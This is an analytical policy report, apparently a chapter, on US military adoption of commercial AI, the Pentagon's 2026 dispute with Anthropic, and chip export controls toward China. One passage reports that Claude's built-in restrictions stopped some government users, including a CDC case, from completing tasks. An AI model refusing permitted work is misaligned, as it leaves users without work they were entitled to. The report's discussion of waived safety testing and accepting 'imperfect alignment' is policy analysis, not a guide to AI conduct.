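OpenAI announced its award a month before the others. OpenAI (2025) described uses in health care for military families, data on purchasing, and cyber defense, and did not mention rivalry. The Pentagon said in its notice that the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). The Pentagon was to pay $2 million up front, or 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what the company would earn.

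When a company dropped its ban on military use, the Pentagon gained access to its model, but contracting and deployment were still slow. OpenAI received its contract 17 months after it changed its policy, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than 14 months after the contract.

### Why the companies changed course

The ChatBIT report can't have caused OpenAI's first move, and it probably had little influence on Meta's. A more general fear of China was present throughout, so it is harder to rule out as a cause.

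The companies also wanted the business. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) describes their pursuit of military contracts. The first awards were small relative to the largest firms' revenue. Meta, which was not among the four winners, took in $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024, about 200 times the ceiling of one award. A company of that size has more to gain from becoming a standard supplier to the government than from a single contract.

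The war in Ukraine had made the threat from cheap drones obvious, which is consistent with OpenAI's work with Anduril. But none of the companies mentioned the war in their statements, and the war doesn't explain why Google or Meta changed its rules when it did. There is even less evidence about staff opinion. Google's managers may have expected less resistance than they met over Project Maven. Weaker opposition would have made military work easier to accept, but the companies would still have needed a reason to pursue it.

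The new administration may have affected Google's timing. Fortune (2025) observed that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI and Meta had changed their rules under Biden, who also wanted agencies to adopt AI.

Better technology probably did more to bring the changes so close together. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said that most AI on offer was not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. A company that bans military work gives up little business while its products are of limited use to the military, but more as they improve. OpenAI attributed the 2026 revision of its national security principles to changes in AI capabilities and safeguards as well as the "global threat environment".

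Rivalry with China may have influenced companies mainly by increasing government demand for their AI. American officials wanted commercial AI partly to stay ahead of their adversaries, and companies would have found that market attractive whatever they thought of China. OpenAI's record fits this explanation fairly well. It cited the race with China when it announced work on air defense with Anduril, but not when it lifted its ban on military use or won its Pentagon contract.

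## The Pentagon's 2026 order to field commercial AI quickly, and its dispute with Anthropic

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to adopt commercial AI faster, explicitly describing the effort as a race. Seven weeks later he cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not allow two uses of its model, Claude. The dispute is harder to explain as part of a race with China, because the Pentagon lost a model whose abilities Hegseth had praised that same week.

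### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued the order as a six-page memorandum. "This transformation is a race," Hegseth wrote, "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. By this account, the military must hurry because American companies improve their models so quickly that an army can fall behind civilians in its own country. Hegseth also mentioned adversaries and an "AI arms race", but never named China and assumed the United States was already ahead.

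In Hegseth's view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make the same trade when they give up some safety for a better chance of winning.

His most demanding target was for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing vendors. Meeting the target would require shortening every step from access to fielding. A vendor would have to supply the model immediately under an existing contract, and security officials would have to approve it within days or weeks.

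Testing would probably suffer most from a 30-day limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, engineers have to train a new Claude model rather than update the old one like ordinary software. Test results for the old model may therefore not hold for the new one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and the limit would leave them little time to try it under realistic conditions.

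Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. His list of "blockers" included security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", so the board can waive tests that only the Pentagon's own rules require. A safer way to save time, also in the order, is for one part of the military to accept a security approval that another has already given. This avoids repeating paperwork and adds little risk if both use the system in similar conditions.

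To speed up adaptation, the order requires any official who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. It also requires program managers to design systems so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help, which is how the Pentagon soon had to replace Claude.

An "any lawful use" clause led to the break with Anthropic. It lets the military use a purchased AI service for any purpose the law permits. Hegseth gave his purchasing chief 180 days, until July 8, to put the clause into every contract for AI services. It shortens negotiations and prevents later arguments about whether a mission breaks the vendor's terms. But some of those terms reflect what the developer knows about its model's weaknesses, and a military that removes those terms needs to find the weaknesses itself.

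Hegseth also named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and six months to give its first demonstration:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation using AI |
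| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring enemies through changing pressure instead of fixed positions |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Other parts of the military had to choose at least three projects to follow these. The Pentagon's AI office ranks them by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much the projects are used and how much they affect missions. A manager who delays a project for more testing could fall in the rankings even if the delay is wise.

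### What the Pentagon has delivered

GenAI.mil, the most visible of the seven projects, opened in December 2025, a month before the order, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users, a little over half of the three million people the order was meant to reach.

New models have reached the GenAI.mil portal slowly. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, discuss Hegseth's plan, announced at SpaceX in January, to bring xAI's Grok onto military networks. Grok reached the portal on August 31, the same day as ChatGPT and more than seven months after the announcement. Comparing that delay with the 30-day target is a little unfair, because the target is easier to meet once a vendor is already on the network, but the order did not make a vendor's first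 approval quick.

Officials who use GenAI.mil disagree about its value. One told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. An order enforced this way can increase use without making anyone more productive. Another official paid privately for Claude and said that 20 minutes with it at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not read an inbox or build agents. This is one person's estimate, and access may vary, since the Pentagon was teaching sailors to build agents in July.

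The order has spread through the services and brought in more vendors. The U.S. Navy has adopted its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* describes the AI deals the Pentagon made in May with Nvidia, SpaceX and others. The other pace-setting projects are harder to judge from outside because their monthly progress reports go to senior Pentagon officials.

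### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since November 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to win Pentagon awards. According to the AI policy analyst Wildeford in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Claude was the only frontier model known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026.

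Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gives an example of what full autonomy could mean: Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attacking are met and launches the weapon. Trump and Xi also reached an understanding on the role of humans in military AI in November 2026.

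The argument began in the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth's order, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was more about the law. Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, later made a similar argument in court, citing the immense collections of personal data that agencies already hold. If that argument is right, "any lawful use" would permit surveillance that Congress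 never considered. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it could not accept the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Amodei until the afternoon of February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

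Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. An officer under attack might not have time for such a call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court's opinion, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), refers to media reports that identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

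The Pentagon also had an ordinary purchasing worry about relying on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes its leaders' shock at realizing how much they depended on Anthropic. In September, Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because its maker might fall behind.

### Punishment and replacement

Hegseth had threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it was too important to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior official had already told Axios that "we are going to make sure they pay a price".

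Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that in a few cases AI could undermine the democratic values it was supposed to defend.

The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning Michael was still trading draft contracts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which suggests he did not believe the company might sabotage military systems.

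OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. Amodei had an obvious interest in discrediting a competitor. Some employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in a court brief, but their companies kept working with the Pentagon. Google's staff had been more successful in their 2018 protest over Project Maven.

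### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under the older law. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. Its judges weighed the harm to "a single private company" against the danger of interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Iran war therefore helped the Pentagon keep excluding Claude while the case continued.

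Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2010 law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But the company cannot view, alter or shut down a model after the military deploys it, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that criticized it so publicly. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had violated its right to free speech. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

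The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by 2–1, under a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company could be a risk even if its intentions were noble. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from doing some tasks. In one such case, described in Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

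Katsas also answered the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. He reasoned that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Hegseth's 30-day target strengthens this reasoning, because a military that changes models often depends more on the company that trains them. But the best protection against a manipulated new version is thorough testing before use, and Hegseth had listed testing among the blockers.

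The majority found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberately deceptive acts. She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

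If Henderson is right, the ruling could remove vendors' limits from military contracts more effectively than Hegseth's order. It could also make some companies less willing to sell to the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

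On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse argued on November 20 that it would probably rehear this one too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise.

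### Whether a vendor should set limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But in the institute's response to Lin's ruling, he argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know before a battle what their software will do, and planning would be much harder if several vendors each had their own list of forbidden missions.

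Amodei shares some of this discomfort with corporate power. In November 2025, he said of AI more broadly, "I'm deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies."

"Veto" may overstate the power Anthropic had. Its limits on the military's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon had accepted these terms, and its security officials had cleared the company while the terms were in force. A supplier that states its limits before signing a contract also gives the customer a chance to buy elsewhere.

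Elected government includes Congress as well as the president and the defense secretary. Congress could limit AI surveillance or autonomous weapons by law, and the Pentagon would then have to respect those limits whichever model it used. This would answer the objection to private control better than an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves gaps in the law as they are. Wildeford thought the Pentagon had a legitimate principle but a terrible way of enforcing it. The case for democratic control supports refusing Anthropic's terms, but gives much less support to forbidding a defense contractor to buy Claude for unrelated civilian work.

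### Moving military work off Claude

Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models by September 10, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. The Pentagon slightly missed both Trump's six-month deadline, which passed in late August, and its chief information officer's 180-day deadline, which passed in early September.

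Even so, this was fast by Pentagon standards. Anthropic's clearance alone had taken 18 months. The two figures cover different steps, and the new vendors may have started their own approvals before the dispute with Anthropic. But that domestic dispute had led senior leaders to set a firm deadline, which probably helped.

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had recommended the break and so had good reason to present the replacement as an improvement. His account needs support from the users.

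The government continued to use some of Anthropic's technology. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. That month Amodei and White House officials also discussed ways to work together on Mythos. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment", because the government had to protect its networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had not explained why it would work on such sensitive projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The exception suggests that officials will tolerate a distrusted vendor when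 they need an ability they can't easily get elsewhere.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, which directs forces from several services, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", including some control over what it buys.

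He based his explanation on the war in Ukraine. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he said in the speech, as reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He emphasized instead a system built to adapt, in which soldiers and engineers would work together, change their equipment as the enemy changed, and make more of the spending decisions close to the front. This would shorten contracting and fielding, and could improve testing because users would report faults to the engineers directly. This kind of testing would work less well for faults that appear only rarely or in a kind of war the unit has not yet fought.

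The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Its leaders wrote in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they will measure success by how quickly problems in the field get usable solutions, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

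Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a one-page memorandum of November 30 set the next deadlines. The team was to send out instructions and have the services create careers in robotics by December 4, and to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should begin operating by October 1. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command is still a plan and has not put any drones into service.

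### How much the rivalry with China explains

Some of the main decisions came before Hegseth's order, so it can't have caused them. By then GenAI.mil was already running, and the Pentagon had already asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Officials had been talking about an AI race for years, and fear of China may have been one reason for Hegseth's general impatience, but the memorandum doesn't assess what the PLA could do or how fast it was improving.

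Race framing probably had more influence on how much risk officials would accept. An official who only wanted better office software would have little reason to write that delay was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Writing that comes close to the behavior that critics of race framing predict, but confirming their prediction would require knowing which tests the Barrier Removal Board waived and whether the systems later failed.

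China had little part in the public quarrel with Anthropic. Hegseth and Michael complained about control over military operations, and Trump also attacked the company's politics. When the appeals judges first considered the case in April, they attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced. If staying ahead of China had mattered most, the Pentagon would have had good reason to keep Claude on Anthropic's terms until it had a replacement, since those terms already allowed intelligence work and cyberattacks. Officials would have worried about a supplier objecting during any serious war, though a defender of Hegseth could argue that a war with China would be the worst time to discover the objection. The incident that alarmed Michael was reportedly a raid on Venezuela.

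Current wars explain some of the hurry better than competition with China does. The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" against Iran, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Commanders in a war want better software immediately, whatever China is doing. Ukraine had shown that cheap drones could destroy expensive weapons, which gave Hegseth a reason to want a drone command regardless of the PLA's AI purchases. But the January order mentions neither Ukraine nor Iran, so these wars account more clearly for the new command and the April court order than for the 30-day target.

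Competition among suppliers also mattered, because the Pentagon wanted to stop depending on one company and Anthropic's rivals wanted the Pentagon's business. Vincent reported that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril would help direct Project Meridian, a new Pentagon study of future warfare. Both may have useful knowledge, but their companies stand to gain if the study recommends the kinds of weapons and software they make.

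Without a Chinese rival, the Pentagon would still have had wars to fight and a supplier it depended on too much. It would probably still have bought commercial AI and demanded control over its use, but perhaps been more patient about testing.

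## Chip export controls and limits on joint research

The main argument for keeping technology from a rival is that it doesn't require trust. An agreement to limit military AI works only if China complies, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check military software. But if advanced chips never reach China, no one there can use them to train a model for the PLA. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that out-innovating China would not be enough, because China subsidizes its industry heavily and steals foreign technology. It wanted the United States to innovate while "denying and delaying" China's access to critical technologies.

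*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes export controls as half of a strategy. The controls hold down China's computing power while American industrial policy and partnerships abroad widen the gap. In theory, a wider gap could also make AI safer, because in a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions. But in his January 2026 order, Hegseth assumed that the United States was ahead and still told the military to accept more risk.

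### Why the controls cover civilian buyers

Before October 2022, the United States mostly tried to keep chips from particular Chinese buyers. CSET examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense firms awarded in 2020, and identified 97 AI chips in public purchase records. American companies had designed nearly all of them. The PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips as civilian customers. If Washington blacklisted one supplier, another could take its place. CSET suggested controlling chips by their technical features rather than by buyer.

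On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, adopted rules requiring a license to send China any chip above a performance threshold. Officials would normally refuse the license. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that earlier limits on Americans' help for weapons programs generally applied only when those Americans knew about the prohibited use. Military-civil fusion made that harder to know, so the new rules applied whoever the buyer was. BIS said China was using advanced computing for military planning, logistics, radar jamming and the design of nuclear weapons and missiles.

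Most of the rules took effect within days. BIS later defended the haste in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

This reasoning treats every Chinese buyer as a possible military buyer, which removes the need to identify the actual ones. It also applies to the United States, where the Pentagon buys its AI models from the same companies that serve the public. A Chinese official could use the same argument to justify restricting trade with almost any large American technology company.

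### Changes to the chip rules, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses required for advanced chips and chipmaking tools sent to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds, more countries, and Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Further limits on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced |
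| April 2025 | License required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Administration says it will allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses required for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The 2023 revision closed an important gap in the export controls. The original threshold combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had a slower connection but calculated just as fast. DeepSeek trained the models behind its breakthrough on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The revised rules considered only computing performance, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips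 won’t affect PLA immediately*.

Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China. The Trump administration required a license for it in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off billions of dollars of inventory. The administration relented in July, and in August it agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes this policy as an attempt to keep some leverage through controlled access. Critics feared that American companies would be funding the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

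In December 2025 Trump went further and moved to allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under several conditions. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers or delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

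The laboratory test can confirm how powerful a chip is but not how the buyer will use it, so the H200 rule also relies on customer checks. In 2022, BIS had considered such checks too weak because of military-civil fusion. The administration argued that the policy would protect the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not claim that military and civilian buyers had become easier to tell apart.

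Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer policy to Beijing's controls on rare earths, which American industry needs. If so, competition over technology both tightened chip export controls and, because China could retaliate, loosened them. Bresnick adds that the Chinese government had not approved H200 imports by June 2026.

Under the H200 rule, exports to Chinese-owned firms outside China still faced a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company might have a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than at its own data center in Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

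Chinese companies could also rent chips. ByteDance and Alibaba trained language models in data centers in other countries, according to Bresnick. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites.

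Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests close White House involvement. BIS called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", using the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.

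### How much computing power military AI needs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while adapting a finished model may take only a few. PLA researchers built ChatBIT by adapting Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama with 100,000 military records. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token of text, so Meta's original training on about a trillion tokens took roughly 8 × 10²² calculations. If the military records averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10¹⁸, or one twenty-thousandth as many. A single Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about six years for the original training and less than three hours for the adaptation.

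The limit in the November rule is also far above what many military projects need. BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a cluster that would score about 32 million. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 would score about 250,000, or 2 percent of the limit. Other rules forbid selling those chips to the PLA, but smuggling sixteen chips is much easier than smuggling two thousand.

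Bresnick notes that several military applications of AI, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. A drone, for example, can recognize a vehicle with a small model on a cheap processor. Fusing data from many sensors and running large language models take more computing power, and the PLA would need many chips if it wanted to offer such models to all its staff, as the Pentagon does through GenAI.mil.

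Chip controls therefore slow military AI mainly by slowing civilian laboratories. This could still matter a great deal, because the PLA depends on those laboratories for its best language models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA will adopt advanced AI more slowly if Chinese companies develop it more slowly. If a chip shortage had delayed DeepSeek's R1 by six months, many of the PLA's requests for it would probably have come about six months later. The same delay would matter less for a system that then spent two years in testing.

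### Evidence that the controls delay Chinese developers

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. FDD, a Washington research group that favors strict controls, cites statements by Chinese founders to argue that computing power has become China's main constraint (FDD 2025). China can't easily make up the shortage at home. Bresnick reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with a combined computing capacity less than 1 percent of what its American competitors would produce.

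*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, which is evidence against the controls because they were in force at the time. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the company used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules. It shows that a threshold with a loophole did not stop a talented company. How long the controls delayed Chinese companies, if at all, is unknown, because no one knows what those companies would have achieved with unlimited chips.

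The effect on the PLA is even harder to see. In 2022, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the controls were unlikely to affect the Chinese military immediately. A year later, another analyst told the newspaper that the revised rules would not affect the PLA's equipment for two or three years because China had stockpiled chips and tools. That period has now passed, but PLA purchasing notices are a poor test of the prediction because they record what units want without showing what they lack.

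The notices show that the PLA still wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A year later another unit requested a server with H20s to run simulations. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The requests contradict his claim, though McFaul and Bresnick cannot estimate how many chips the PLA uses, and many other notices require domestic technology.

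Denial also has a verification problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries and prevent access through the cloud, but do not provide it. An agreement on military AI would be hard to verify, as advocates of denial argue, but smugglers and shell companies exploit a similar weakness in the chip rules. Unlike a violation of such an agreement, a violation of the chip rules leaves a physical object that investigators can look for.

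### Domestic chips and state customers

Critics say that export controls speed up the development of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but make its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified. Beijing has told operators of domestic data centers to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Zhipu, whose GLM models the PLA has requested, has trained a model on domestic chips. Future American controls would have less effect on a PLA supplied by Huawei.

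Bresnick doubts that looser controls would do much to change this. Chinese leaders identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, and they know that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, so they have reason to subsidize domestic chips even when American sales are allowed. This argument is persuasive about government subsidies but less so about private companies, which would often prefer a better Nvidia chip if they could count on getting it.

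The evidence from older sanctions is mixed. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of dual-use goods with military applications. They compared the restricted goods with similar goods the rule narrowly left out. Chinese firms that relied on the restricted goods cut their imports sharply, but raised research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. But in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending among Chinese companies placed on the Entity List, Washington's trade blacklist.

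The two results may differ because the policies were different. A company that loses one imported product can try to invent a substitute, knowing that other Chinese firms need one too. A blacklisted company may lose suppliers and customers at once. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that blacklisting significantly reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets, which would leave less money for research. The chip controls since 2022 resemble the 2007 rule more closely because they restrict a product, but advanced chips are much harder to copy than most dual-use goods.

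Lost revenue could also push a company toward state and military customers, but the evidence for this is thin. iFlytek won many PLA contracts after Washington blacklisted it in 2019, but it already had a license for military work. Albertson and colleagues measured companies' lost business, not who replaced their customers. According to Lawfare, Chinese developers of generative AI must also satisfy the state's content and security standards before they can enter the market, so they would be close to the government even without American sanctions.

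### How joint research can carry knowledge to the PLA

Laboratories owe much of their success to experience rather than to physical goods such as chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) warned that technical expertise, management skills and business networks are much harder to confine to their intended users than goods are.

*Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), made military research ties a public issue. The title comes from a PLA saying about picking flowers in foreign lands to make honey in China. ASPI estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. Dozens of them had hidden their military affiliation, some by naming civilian-sounding institutes that were part of PLA universities. ASPI also counted 734 articles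 that PLA scientists wrote with foreign colleagues in 2017, up from 95 in 2007.

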